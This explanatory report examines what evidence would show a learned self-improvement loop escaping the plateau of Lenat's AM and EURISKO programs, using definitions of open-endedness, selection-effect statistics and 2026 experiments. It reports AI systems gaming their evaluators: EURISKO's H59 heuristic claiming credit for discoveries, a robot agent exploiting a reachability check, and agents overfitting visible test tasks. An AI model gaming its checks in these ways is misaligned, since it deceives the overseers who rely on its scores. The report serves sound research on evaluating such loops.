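# What evidence would show that a learned self-improvement loop has escaped the plateau of the early symbolic programs

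## How the early symbolic programs improved themselves, and why they stopped

Self-improving programs use their own results to get better at producing further results. The best-known early attempts came from symbolic artificial intelligence (AI), in which programmers write knowledge by hand as explicit rules and named concepts for a program to manipulate. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, developed two of these programs, AM and its successor EURISKO, in the 1970s and early 1980s. Each added to its own stock of knowledge and produced surprising results for a while, then ran out of valuable new ones. This report calls that stopping point the symbolic plateau.

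Today's systems learn from data. In a learned loop, a trained model's outputs or experience feed back into the model, its code or its training. For example, a language model trains on its own best answers, an agent rewrites the program that runs it, or a company uses one model to help build the next. Some developers speak of recursive self-improvement, in which each gain makes the next one easier to get. But AM also improved at first, and early gains look much the same whether or not a limit lies ahead. A limit can also move from one part of a loop to another, such as the scoring, the data or the people who do the repairs. Recognising such a relocated failure takes some detailed knowledge of how the original failure happened.

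### AM

AM (Automated Mathematician) was Lenat's doctoral project, which Stanford accepted in 1976. The program made up mathematical definitions and proposed conjectures, but it proved nothing. *AM article for AI Handbook* (Lenat, 1979) describes how it worked.

Each concept in AM was a frame, a record with named slots. The frame for prime numbers had slots for definitions, examples (such as 2, 3, 5 and 7), more general and more special concepts, conjectures, and a numerical worth, which was 800. Lenat started AM off with 115 frames, mostly about sets and operations on them, and left most of the slots empty. AM worked only by choosing an empty slot and trying to fill it.

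AM chose its next task from an agenda, a list of small tasks such as "fill in examples of primes". Each task had reasons attached, which AM combined into a rating, and AM always took the task with the highest rating. It also allowed more time and memory for tasks with better reasons before giving up on them.

About 250 heuristics, which were if-then rules of thumb, guided AM. Roughly, one of them added the task "generalise this concept" when AM found very few examples of a concept, because a slightly looser version may be more interesting. A heuristic could fill a slot, create a new concept or put a task on the agenda. Each was attached to a particular concept and also applied to all of that concept's specialisations. To work on set equality, for example, AM gathered the rules for set equality, predicates, activities and so on up to "anything". Lenat wrote all the rules by hand, and AM could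 not change them.

In one run, for example, AM had recently defined the divisors of a number, and a heuristic about extreme cases led it to look for numbers with very few divisors. It found no numbers with zero divisors, only the number 1 with one, 24 examples with two, and 11 with three. The numbers with three divisors were all perfect squares, so AM took their square roots. In every case it tried, the root had two divisors, and AM raised the ratings of all the concepts involved. The user then renamed the numbers with two divisors "Primes".

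AM's concept of numbers had come from a similar accident. Random pairs of sets are hardly ever equal, so the rule about rare concepts loosened set equality into "has the same length as". A heuristic named CANONIZE then searched for a standard form that would turn lists of the same length into identical lists. According to the reconstruction in *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1986), AM found one by replacing every element of a list with the symbol T. A list of five Ts can represent the number five, and Lenat named these lists "Numbers".

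In a couple of hours, AM defined about 300 new concepts, and roughly half were already standard in mathematics. It rediscovered addition and multiplication, the unique factorisation of numbers into primes, and Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes). Lenat also credits it with a new result about numbers that have unusually many divisors.

Lenat told the journalist George Johnson that after about the first 200 discoveries, AM's "hit rate", the share of its new concepts that were any good, fell from 62.5% to under 10%. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, gives numbers that are both odd and even as an example of the later concepts. AM never got near fractions, and its number theory stalled because it lacked ideas such as the remainder. Lenat's explanation was that he had written the heuristics for sets, and AM was now applying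 them to numbers. To check this, he added some new heuristics by hand, and the hit rate rose slightly. The rise fits his explanation but is too small to rule out others.

### EURISKO

Lenat's remedy was to have the program discover heuristics too. EURISKO represented each heuristic as a concept with slots and its own worth, so the rules that generalised, specialised or discarded mathematical ideas could do the same to other rules. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes a cycle in which the program gathers data about its newest concepts, looks for regularities, forms and tests hypotheses, defines new concepts that shorten the useful hypotheses, and begins again. Occasionally it also uses hindsight to derive a new heuristic, and more rarely it changes how it represents its knowledge. Lenat added these two steps after seeing what AM did.

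Editing heuristics automatically worked badly for years. "Time after time, the results were terrible," Lenat recalls in *EURISKO*, his 1983 account of the program. Each heuristic then consisted of two large blocks of Lisp code, an IF part and a THEN part, sometimes more than a page long each. Small edits to a page of code usually break it. Over about six years, Lenat split the two blocks into dozens of narrower slots, the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the same editing operations began to produce sensible rules.

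One episode shows the kind of learning Lenat wanted. EURISKO altered a successful heuristic by changing an AND in its condition to an OR. The new version seemed to apply to more situations but was useful in no more of them, so EURISKO deleted it. It then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, tried them out, and permanently kept one that ruled out that kind of edit. The result is modest, but it changed how EURISKO would make later changes.

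EURISKO's famous result came from Trillion Credit Squadron, a contest within the science-fiction war game Traveller. Players design a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Each ship has some 50 parameters, and a fleet can hold up to 100 ships. Lenat typed in 146 concepts and a reasonable starting fleet of twenty big ships. EURISKO then simulated battles, compared the winning and losing designs, wrote rules that would have favoured the winning design, and tested those rules on old and new battles. Johnson reports some 10,000 battles, and Lenat reports 1,300 hours of computing.

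EURISKO designed a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small missiles. It won the 1981 national tournament, where nearly everyone else brought about twenty giant ships with one enormous gun each. The organisers rewrote the rules, but in 1982 a very different EURISKO fleet, fast and almost without armour, won again. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then asked him not to come back.

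By Lenat's own account, EURISKO had mainly found loopholes in the rules for fleets. Under the 1981 rules, for example, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew and put 101 aboard. The first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. But one heuristic it learned under those rules, "choose a nearly, but not quite, extreme solution", also helped to design the 1982 fleet, after the rules had changed.

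Lenat also helped EURISKO. After every 12 hours or so of machine time, usually in the morning, he read the output, removed heuristics he judged invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. He credited himself with 60% of the win and the program with 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. That split is his impression. He reports no run without his intervention, so we can't tell what fleet EURISKO would have designed on its own.

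EURISKO did less well in mathematics. It spent about 500 hours on set theory and number theory and considered a thousand further concepts, of which Lenat counted 200 as interesting. Eleven were useful new heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to mathematics. Lenat guessed that great minds had already found most of what elementary mathematics had to offer, or that he had organised the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

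H59 was one of the first heuristics that EURISKO synthesised, and its worth rose almost at once to 999 out of 1000. Lenat watched it closely and found that whenever a new conjecture with a high worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was harder to fix than to find, because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually moved a small part of the program into a protected layer that the rest could not modify.

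### Explanations of the plateau

*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, by Lenat and Brown, explains AM's success more by its representation of concepts than by its heuristics, an argument Lenat details in his EURISKO paper. AM stored the definition of a concept as a short piece of Lisp that returns true or false. The definition of "set of sets", for example, checks that a thing is a set and that every member of it is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" in that code defines a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Small blind edits often produced real mathematics because Lisp's building blocks are close to those of mathematics. In effect, AM was searching the space of short Lisp programs, where useful concepts happened to be common.

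As AM built new concepts on top of old ones, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same edits no longer happened to produce useful concepts. On this view, early EURISKO was worse off from the start, because Lisp is not especially well suited to expressing rules of thumb.

The best evidence for this diagnosis is that good results returned when Lenat cut EURISKO's rules into small pieces. But he made the change gradually over six years, while also reworking the rest of the program. He also concedes that his argument is circular, because he drew his criteria for a suitable field from the same successes and failures they are supposed to explain. He wrote that the criteria still had to be tested to see whether they would predict anything in a new field.

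Other researchers had a more basic complaint, that outsiders could not tell what AM actually did. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used it as their example of a large, impressive program whose techniques remain "somewhat obscure". Their introduction, reprinted in Partridge (1990), describes a habit in the field at large. A researcher writes a big program and then a theory of how it works, but the theory does not match the code in detail. People then take the program's performance as support for a theory it did not test. If that is true of AM, the program did rediscover primes, but this is weak support for Lenat's claim that a few hundred general heuristics suffice to guide mathematical research. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, made a related point in the AI Digest, an online newsletter. He considered AM's behaviour a success but its method a failure, because nobody had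 done the follow-up studies that would show why it worked and why it stopped.

Ken Haase came closest to replicating this work. At MIT he rebuilt EURISKO as CYRANO, and an early version reproduced about half of AM's reported performance. Haase called the Lenat and Brown analysis correct but incomplete. He observed that multiplication was only one edit from AM's starting point and the divisors of a number only five, so exhaustive search would eventually have found both. The harder part was creating new concepts, such as numbers, in which later searches could run.

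For self-improvement to continue, the output of each discovery has to be usable as input to the next. Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) calls this requirement closure and shows where AM failed to meet it. CANONIZE, the heuristic that produced "Numbers", could recognise only a handful of simple changes to lists, such as reordering them or dropping elements. It turned lists into rows of Ts, which had no such structure left to find, so it could do nothing with its own output. AM used CANONIZE only once, to produce "Numbers", on which all of its number theory rested.

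This part of Haase's case is solid, since it follows from how the heuristic worked. His larger idea, that a program with closure would keep discovering, was a conjecture. In 1987 CYRANO had not advanced far enough to test it, and Haase called his proposals for discarding useless new concepts speculation. He also didn't think closure would be enough, because the space of possible concepts grows with each cycle. He expected that any such program would eventually have to improve its own search too, which was the problem Lenat had originally set out to solve.

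### The failure conditions

The programs ran short of good search heuristics. AM could not create heuristics at all, and EURISKO found no powerful ones in mathematics. Lenat also represented EURISKO's control procedure as concepts so that the program could rewrite it, but the rewrites "always resulted in bugs".

They also worked in a vocabulary that was fixed or nearly so. AM's slots never changed. EURISKO did add new kinds of slot, about one for every seven heuristics. When the "Parts" slot in its microchip designs filled up, it split the slot into gates, wires and so on, which reorganized the information it already had. It also could not discover anything its simulators did not model. In Lenat's example, a program that experiments in a simulation of Newtonian physics may rediscover Newton's laws but will never discover Einstein's.

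The evaluator could be gamed. H59 did it by editing the record on which its own score depended. The Traveller fleet similarly exploited gaps between the game's rules and realistic combat. Lenat was happy with the fleet because he wanted to win the tournament, but exploiting a loophole in the scoring is a failure when the score stands in for some other goal.

Finally, people supplied much of the judgement, and did more than remove bad heuristics in the morning. Both programs made up names for their new concepts, but people often supplied better ones. Lenat also replaced a slow factoring method of EURISKO's with a fast one. In the microchip work, James Gibbons, a Stanford professor, decided that the program was combining materials at too low a level, and it produced its best device only after the team moved it to a higher one.

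Lenat's accounts document the gaming and the human judgement directly. The claim that AM's yield fell because its heuristics or its vocabulary had gone stale is an inference, and his one small test, adding heuristics by hand, does not distinguish between the two explanations.

### The parts of a learned loop

A learned loop can fail in each of these ways, and a small example shows where each failure might occur. Suppose a language model writes four solutions to each of 1,000 arithmetic word problems with known answers. A checker, which is a few lines of ordinary code, accepts the solutions whose final number matches the known answer. Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, makes the model more likely to write solutions like the accepted ones. The process then repeats.

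The model is the solver, which does the tasks. The checker is the evaluator, which scores the candidates and so determines what can change the model. The improver proposes changes to the system. Here it is the fine-tuning procedure and its settings, such as the choice of four solutions per problem. One pass through the whole process is a round. Only the solver changes from round to round here, while the improver and the evaluator stay as their programmers wrote them. AM was similar, with a growing stock of concepts and a fixed set of heuristics. EURISKO put the improver inside the loop, because its heuristics could rewrite one another.

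Suppose that after several rounds the model reliably solves 800 of the problems and never solves the other 200. The new training examples then show only what the model can already do, because the checker never accepts a solution to any of the 200. Progress continues only if practice on the 800 happens to help with the 200, or if somebody adds new material. The checker also checks only the final number, so it accepts a solution with two mistakes that cancel out, and fine-tuning makes such solutions more common.

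The obvious repairs can move the failure elsewhere. If the programmers replace the checker with a second model that grades the reasoning, the solver may learn to write whatever that grader scores highly. If they add easier problems that lead up to the 200, the scores may rise again, but someone outside the loop will have had to see what was missing and choose the problems, much as Lenat did when he decided that AM's heuristics no longer suited its concepts and added new ones by hand.

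## What escaping the plateau would mean

The arithmetic loop can at best solve all 1,000 of its problems. After that, the checker has nothing more to reward, and further rounds change little. Most work on self-improvement has a similar ceiling. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,250 recent papers and separate bounded self-refinement from open-ended self-improvement. In the bounded kind, a system improves against a fixed external evaluator, and they expect it to converge. In the open-ended kind, the system also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement. They place nearly all the papers in the bounded group.

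This definition is easy to apply because it mostly requires looking at how a system is built. But a system can meet it and still get stuck. EURISKO, for example, rewrote some of its own heuristics but still ran short of good mathematics. A useful definition of escape must also consider what the loop produces.

### Output that stays novel and learnable

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness by what an observer can predict. A system produces a series of artifacts, such as research papers or successive versions of a game-playing program. The observer studies the first t artifacts and then tries to predict a later one, artifact T. The expected error of that prediction is ℓ(t, T).

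An open-ended system must produce output that is both novel and learnable. The output is novel if a harder-to-predict artifact always lies further ahead, so that for every t and every later T there is some T′ after T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). It is learnable if studying more of the series always makes later artifacts easier to predict, so that ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

A television showing random static fails this test because the observer soon learns that every pattern is equally likely, and from then on no picture is more surprising than the last. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels stays surprising but isn't learnable, because watching the old channels doesn't help anyone predict the next one. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a success because it kept finding winning moves that experts would rarely have played, and people who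 studied its games got better at playing against it.

Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. A system that designs aircraft may be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse can learn nothing from the designs and a superintelligent alien may find nothing new in them. Hughes and colleagues treat humans as the observers who matter most. They also require the observer to choose the error measure in advance, without knowledge of the system, and that choice determines which features of the output count as interesting. The choice would matter a lot for AM, because a measure that treated all new definitions alike would not separate the prime numbers from AM's late and useless concepts.

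### Performance that keeps requiring new information

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that a stream of novel, learnable output need not make a system better at anything. Their definition starts from reward. They work with bandits, a simple model of learning in which an agent repeatedly picks an action, receives a reward, and must learn which actions give high rewards.

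Zhu and Van Roy define the bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ as the least an agent must know about its environment to choose actions that earn ρ on average. In symbols, B(ρ) is the smallest value of I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing an action A with an expected reward of at least ρ. θ stands for the unknown facts that determine the payoffs, and I, the mutual information, measures how much the choice of action reflects those facts.

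An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the bit-equivalent of its rewards, averaged over the run, grow in proportion to time. Roughly, reaching the agent's performance after 2,000 steps must take twice as much knowledge as reaching its performance after 1,000.

Their example of such an environment amounts to an endless row of switches. Each switch has a fixed, unknown payoff drawn from a bell curve centred on −1, so only about one in six is worth turning on. The agent turns on any finite set of switches and sees their total payoff plus noise. To earn more, it has to identify more of the good switches, and there are always more to find.

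An agent that considers only the first 50 switches eventually learns all it can use. Thompson sampling, a standard method that acts on a random guess consistent with the evidence so far, fails when applied to the whole row because it tries to turn on infinitely many switches at once. Zhu and Van Roy prove that it works if the agent considers a limited number of switches and increases that number at a suitable pace. But they list as a limitation that people have to supply the schedule for increasing it. The definition also covers only bandits so far, and nobody has a way to compute a bit-equivalent for a language model.

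### Three hard cases

A program that prints 1, then 11, then 111, and so on forever produces output that grows without limit, but it does not meet the definition of Hughes and colleagues because an observer who has spotted the rule can predict every number exactly. Printing random digits instead would not meet it either. The observer would get more digits wrong as the numbers grew longer, but seeing more of the history would not help them predict the next number. If the reward is the length of the number, the bit-equivalent is zero, since the program can earn any reward without knowing anything about the world. The program also never changes its criteria, so it is not open-ended on the survey's definition, although its score under a fixed evaluator never converges.

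A system that climbs to 100% on one benchmark would count as bounded under both the survey by Chen and colleagues and Zhu and Van Roy's definition. If the benchmark has 1,000 questions with four options each, 2,000 bits are enough to specify every correct answer, however hard the questions are, so there is a limit to the knowledge that a better score can require. By Hughes and colleagues' criteria, the successive answer sheets may be novel and learnable as the score rises, but they stop changing once it reaches 100%.

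The benchmark runs out because it has finitely many possible answers. A capped score alone doesn't cause this. In another version of the switch problem, the total only sets the probability of a yes-or-no success. That probability can never exceed 100%, but the environment is still open-ended because each step towards 100% takes more knowledge than the last. A system at the top of the benchmark may still be improving in ways the benchmark cannot measure.

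A system that improves forever but ever more slowly may count as open-ended under one definition and not another. Zhu and Van Roy analyse an endless row of slot machines where trying one teaches the agent nothing about the payoffs of the others. They prove that the average bit-equivalent can grow no faster than the logarithm of time, or at most about 10 bits after a thousand tries and 20 after a million. This growth is too slow to count as open-ended by their definition. Hughes and colleagues require only that something harder to predict eventually turns up, however long it takes, so even a very slow system can pass. The survey's definition depends on whether the criteria change, not on speed.

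Zhu and Van Roy's stricter definition is more useful here because a plateau in practice looks much like very slow growth. AM, for example, kept producing concepts, but good ones became rare.

A workable standard for a learned loop combines parts of each definition. The loop should keep improving on a measure that people set outside it, and its gains should keep depending on things it did not know before. A claim that it has escaped the plateau should state the rate of improvement, the period covered, and how much people helped during that period.

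### The optimistic argument

The case for expecting learned loops to escape is short:

1. The symbolic programs stopped because of particular conditions, such as hand-written heuristics that went stale and a nearly fixed vocabulary.
2. Learned loops do not have those conditions.
3. So learned loops will not stop.

Premise 1 is less certain than it looks, because Lenat's evidence does not establish which condition stopped his programs. He also suspected that elementary mathematics had little left to discover. If so, the limit was in the subject, and a learned loop working on it would reach the same limit.

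Premise 2 has some support. AM edited its concepts blindly, but Hughes and colleagues point out that large models trained on human data can make sensible variations on almost anything and have learned a good deal about what people find interesting. This difference matters because deciding which new ideas to pursue was a large part of AM's trouble.

A language model can estimate what a human would want to learn next, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, doubt that this is enough. An artificial system with a different architecture and different knowledge might learn more from something else. They also think it is unclear whether the model can tell promising directions from dead ends in areas where humans have no intuition yet.

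Cao and Yang (2026) attack premise 2 more directly in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, arguing that today's systems still search inside a frame that people supply. They describe a vocabulary gap and a verifier gap. A new concept is worth adding to the vocabulary if it shortens the solutions to a whole family of tasks by more than the length of its own description, and if it makes some previously unreachable tasks reachable. The verifier gap is the difficulty of recognising such a concept when it first appears, because the tasks that would prove its worth may not exist yet. AM's "Numbers" illustrates this, since a test confined to set theory could not have shown the concept's worth.

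Cao and Yang claim that no current system would invent the idea of number if it were trained without any mathematics and shown scenes of apples and chairs. This is a thought experiment, and they report no test of it. They concede that DreamCoder, a program that turns recurring pieces of its own code into reusable functions, already builds vocabulary in a limited way, though its tasks are fixed and its evaluator is supplied.

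The part of their case about verifiers has better support. Chen and colleagues conclude in their survey that self-training works where a machine can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where it can't. This is the surveyors' interpretation of a young literature, which they sorted largely by keywords, so it is better evidence that the pattern exists than of how strong it is.

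Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because removing the causes of one breakdown does not rule out others. AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants, had no hand-written rules of thumb to go stale. But Hughes and colleagues report that its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, because the tasks were not rich enough and its neural network was too small. The argument does support the weaker claim that learned loops may run a good deal further than AM did before they stop.

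AdA was limited by its tasks and its network, whereas AM was limited by its heuristics and concepts. A shift like this can be progress, since fixing one bottleneck tends to expose the next. It is a relocated failure when the result people care about doesn't improve, or when someone outside the loop has to clear each new obstacle. Both happened in a long robotics experiment in 2026.

### A robot loop that kept passing its tests

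In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) gave coding agents built on OpenAI's models control over the software of a simulated kitchen robot. The target task, which takes about fifteen steps, was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge and move anything already there to another shelf. The agents wrote task programs, revised a library of skills such as finding and grasping objects, and installed outside models. People could repair only the harness, meaning the evaluators, the tests, the loop's memory and the description of the robot's motors.

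To be accepted, a change to a skill had to fix a recorded failure in a replay, then beat the old version on new scenes and on a task the agent had never seen. Over 123 rounds, the loop kept accepting changes that passed the tests in force at the time, but the agent never succeeded at the fridge task.

The loop made good progress early on. The condiments started out of the robot's view, and at first the evaluator misreported the cause of the failures, so the agent kept trying to improve how it chose among the wrong objects. After a person fixed the evaluator to report that the target was not visible, the agent requested a model for choosing viewpoints, found a bug in it, and built a skill for looking around. By round 16, the robot was searching for objects it could not see.

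The top shelf was much harder. The robot's vision models could find shelves but could not tell which one was on top. The agent tried to define "top" through geometry, and the skill grew to about 3,000 lines of code with 33 adjustable thresholds. All 27 attempts fixed the same one of the two recorded failures and left the other unfixed. One version passed every test in round 36, then stopped working as the robot's viewpoints changed. A modest vision-language model, which takes both images and text, picked the right shelf in all four recorded views that Wang tried. The coding agent was itself such a model and had seen pictures of the failures, but it could pass that understanding to the robot only through code. A human had to suggest using a vision-language model, and the robot's code never called the first ones the agent installed.

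Long tasks caused a different problem. A task succeeds only if every step does, so the gain from improving one step is the size of the improvement multiplied by the chance of reaching that step and the chance of finishing afterwards. Suppose a better grasp succeeds 80% of the time, up from 40%, but the robot reaches the grasp in only 5% of runs and completes the rest in 5% of the runs where the grasp works. Overall success then rises by 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.05, or one run in a thousand. Few runs reach the later steps, so the loop also learns little about them. In round 118, a new grasp won repeated comparisons on unseen scenes, but the next five rounds produced no successes.

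The agent could game the evaluator here too. The evaluator counted any object within a sphere around the base of the arm as "reachable", and the agent learned to park the robot so that the target sat almost exactly on the sphere's surface, where the grasp failed. This is close to what EURISKO did with its crews of 101. About two dozen changes also passed the test on replays of failures the agent had studied, because the old version already did so well on the fresh scenes that the test required no improvement.

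The loop's memory also contained errors. The harness misfiled some of the agent's requests for new models as code and recorded them as failed attempts. The agent later read these records and declined to repeat a request that nobody had acted on.

People made 113 repairs to the harness, about two for every skill change the loop accepted. Wang calls the loop "recursive in the wrong place" because the agent improved the robot, but only humans improved the system that evaluated it. The agent produced some of the best reports of harness bugs when explaining why it was declining to change a skill.

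Wang suggests that a loop needs three things before accepted changes can add up. The evidence has to show the true cause of a failure, the agent has to be allowed to make a change that fixes it, and the test has to distinguish better changes from worse ones. Software largely provides all three, so one could argue that robots are a special case. Wang's experiment is also weak support for a general law. It was a single run in one simulated kitchen with no comparison system, and Wang changed the agent's model or settings twice during it. He cannot say whether a stronger agent or more computing would have solved the task.

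Robot loops can do better than this. *ReSkill* (2026) describes one that tests each change on the complete task before adopting it. Average success over ten tasks rose from 30.0% to 86.2%, but this was measured on the same fixed layouts that the loop used for development. Its checks on individual steps still missed failures, and in one task 24 of the last 26 failures passed every check.

### What a finite run can show

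Evidence that a loop has escaped the plateau doesn't have to prove that improvement will continue forever, which no finite run could do. Hughes and colleagues allow for systems that are open-ended up to a stated time horizon, and AdA qualifies with a horizon of about a month.

Evidence can also favour one hypothesis over another without proving either. Suppose a healthy loop shows a measurable gain in half of its rounds, while a stalled loop shows one in only one round out of twenty, because of measurement error. Ten rounds in a row without a gain are about 600 times more likely if the loop has stalled. Someone who initially thought the loop was 100 times more likely to be healthy than stalled should now think it is about six times more likely to be stalled.

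This works only if each round provides separate evidence. In Wang's run, the simulator was deterministic and reused the same four starting scenes for each task, so the fridge results were identical for more than a dozen rounds. Those rounds showed that the loop was stuck, but they count as far fewer than a dozen independent tests of what the robot could do.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber give a theoretical reason to take a long period without breakthroughs seriously. They study how far a computer can compress data as it gets more time to search for a shorter description. Under their assumptions, the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and experiments on three kinds of very simple computer match this. But the same record of past breakthroughs supports a far more hopeful forecast under one of their starting assumptions than under another. Whether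 learned loops behave like this is an open question.

Continued improvement is harder to interpret than a stall, because for the first 999 rounds a loop that will stall at round 1,000 may look exactly like one that never will. A successful run is therefore most informative when someone has predicted a specific limit beforehand. If the loop should exhaust its starting data by round 50, audited gains in rounds 51 to 100 are strong evidence against that limit, but weak evidence against limits nobody has thought of.

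### Five different claims

"The loop improves itself" can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, distinguish five claims:

- A better product: the final system beats the initial one on tasks, and with a grader, that played no part in the loop's choices.
- Accumulation: the audited score rises over successive rounds.
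- Repeatability: the whole loop produces gains again when someone reruns it from the same start.
- A better improver: a later improver produces better systems than an earlier one, from the same starting system and with the same budget.
- Compounding: the advantage of each new improver over the last grows over successive rounds.

A loop whose improver never changes can satisfy the first three. An improver can also get better without raising the scores, for instance when the solver is already near the top of its benchmark. Wang's robot did not produce a better product on its target task, even as the list of accepted changes grew.

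Open-ended improvement does not require compounding, the most dramatic of the five. In the endless row of switches, the agent follows one fixed procedure and keeps learning useful things forever. A better improver does not guarantee open-ended improvement either, since EURISKO learned to avoid one kind of bad edit but still stalled in mathematics.

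## Separating real gains from the effects of selection

All five claims start from a score that went up. The most readily available score is the development score, which the loop uses to choose its own changes. This score can rise when nothing has improved, because the loop tries many changes, scores each one on a test with some random error, and keeps whichever scores best, so the best score is partly due to luck.

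### A loop in which nothing improves

Chen and colleagues, who drew up the list of five claims, calculate how large this effect is when no proposal improves the system. In their hypothetical example, a loop scores a starting system and then N proposals. Each proposal is exactly as good as the starting system, so the scores differ only because of independent random errors. The loop adopts a proposal whenever its score beats the best so far.

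The first proposal has an even chance of outscoring the starting system. The second must get the highest of three scores, and since the three systems are equally good, its chance is one in three. Proposal i must get the highest of i + 1 scores, so its chance is 1/(i + 1). The expected number of adopted changes is therefore 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1). That comes to 2.9 for 25 proposals, 4.2 for 99 and 6.5 for 1,000.

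The apparent gain depends on how noisy the test is. If the errors are normally distributed, the expected gain is the standard error of one score times the expected maximum of N + 1 draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 draws, that maximum is 2.51.

Suppose the test has 500 tasks and the system solves about 55% of them. The standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. After 99 worthless proposals, the development score will have risen by about 2.51 × 2.2, or 5.6 points, to nearly 61%. The same calculation for other numbers of proposals gives:

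| Worthless proposals | Expected adoptions | Apparent gain, in standard errors | Apparent gain on the 500-task test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 4.4 points |
| 99 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 5.6 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 7.2 points |

This loop's true performance never changes, but its measured score would rise quickly at first and then more slowly, much as AM's progress did. If the developers tested the final system on fresh tasks with an unbiased grader, the expected gain would be zero. The inflation depends on the total number of candidates, so twelve rounds with eight candidates each inflate the score as much as 96 rounds with one.

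### Shared tasks and adaptive proposals

The 5.6 points depend on the candidates' errors being independent, which would be about right if each candidate had its own random sample of 500 tasks. Most loops test every candidate on the same 500, so an unusually easy sample raises all the scores. This shared error cancels out when candidates are compared, and only the tasks on which their results differ can separate them.

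If any two candidates disagree on only 10% of the tasks, the expected gain falls from 5.6 points to about 2.5. Ties aside, the loop still adopts about 4.2 candidates on average, because the order of the scores is still random. If all the candidates behave identically, the loop adopts nothing.

The error can also be much larger. A coding agent that sees which tasks it failed can write special cases for them, and could in principle score 100% without improving on other tasks. Chen and colleagues therefore call their result a reference point for real loops rather than a bound. They also cite studies that found less overfitting to reused tests than worst-case theory predicts, on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet and the competition site Kaggle.

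### Selection effects in two real loops

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, had four Claude Opus 5.5 agents post-train a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Post-training turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Over 104 hours, the agents requested 255 full evaluations on six development tasks and could see every score and graded answer.

Some of the leading candidates were later evaluated again with new random seeds, which change the answers a model happens to produce. Chen and colleagues report that for 19 of 23 candidates, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. Without a selection effect, that should happen for only 11 or 12, so the candidates had become leaders partly because their first scores were lucky.

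Zhou and colleagues also kept a held-out suite that the agents did not know about. The agents' score there rose from 9.2 to 48.2, which is far too much for luck to explain, while the vendor's own assistant version of the model scored 47.9. On the development tasks, the agents' model scored 67.3 and the vendor's 66.5 when remeasured after the campaign. Under the protocol the agents had worked with, the agents' model averaged 66.1 over three seeds and the vendor's averaged 66.4. This evidence, all from one campaign, supports the claim that the agents matched the vendor's version, but not that they surpassed it.

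Chen and Feng (2026), in *MedForge-RSI*, tried to improve a detector of faked medical scans without retraining it. The detector studied its own errors, then wrote notes and image-analysis tools to use on later scans. They ran 49 registered configurations of this loop for 20 rounds each. The strongest configuration raised average accuracy across four 200-image test sets from 75.0% to 84.4%.

Choosing the best of 49 results can overstate the gain, just as choosing the best of 49 proposals can. With 800 images, the standard error is about 1.5 points. If all the configurations had been equally good and their errors independent, the winner would have looked about 3.4 points better than it was. Selection would then leave most of the 9.4-point gain unexplained, and accuracy on a separate set of 4,000 images also rose, from 76.5% to 87.9%. So the detector probably did improve. But Chen and Feng found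 that the best result from a single run often failed to replicate when the loop learned from a different stream of images.

Their acceptance test required a proposal to do no net harm on the 40 images from the current round and to lose no more than one correct answer on 100 validation images, so a useless change could often pass. A five-character bug in the scoring code once made the old and new versions tie every time, and every proposal passed for a day without anyone noticing. They now ignore a round's test result if the unchanged system fails to reproduce at least 70% of the answers it is known to have got right.

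### Checks on a rising score

The most direct remedy is to audit the system using tasks and a grader that played no part in the loop's choices. This removes the selection effect because the winner's luck on the development tasks doesn't count toward its audit score. But if developers audit ten equally good checkpoints and report the best score, that score is inflated by about 1.5 standard errors, assuming independent errors. An audit can also be too small to detect a real gain. If the first and final systems disagree on 10% of 500 fresh tasks, the measured difference between them has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the audit could easily miss a gain of 2 points.

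A null control measures the selection effect. Researchers run the same loop with the same number of proposals, but shuffle the feedback or supply proposals that cannot help. If the real loop's development score rises no more than the control's, selection alone is enough to explain the rise. However, an improver given shuffled feedback cannot learn the quirks of the test, so this control may underestimate score inflation in a loop whose improver can.

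Neither check rules out a lucky run. The improver's proposals are partly random, and one good early idea can influence everything after it. Researchers can test for this by running the whole loop several times from the same start and auditing each result. Scoring one final system with several seeds measures only the noise in the evaluation. Two successful runs are better evidence than one but still weak, because a loop that works half the time will succeed twice in a row a quarter of the time.

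A gain can be real and repeatable without coming from the loop's method of improvement. The starting system might have done as well with the same computing power, for example by producing many answers and choosing the best. A matched-budget comparison tests this by giving the loop and a simpler alternative the same amount of a stated resource. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the loop with a fixed improver given the same number of proposals, or with a larger search using the initial system. They warn that equal numbers of proposals can involve very different amounts of text or training, so researchers need to state which resource they matched.

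### REUSE

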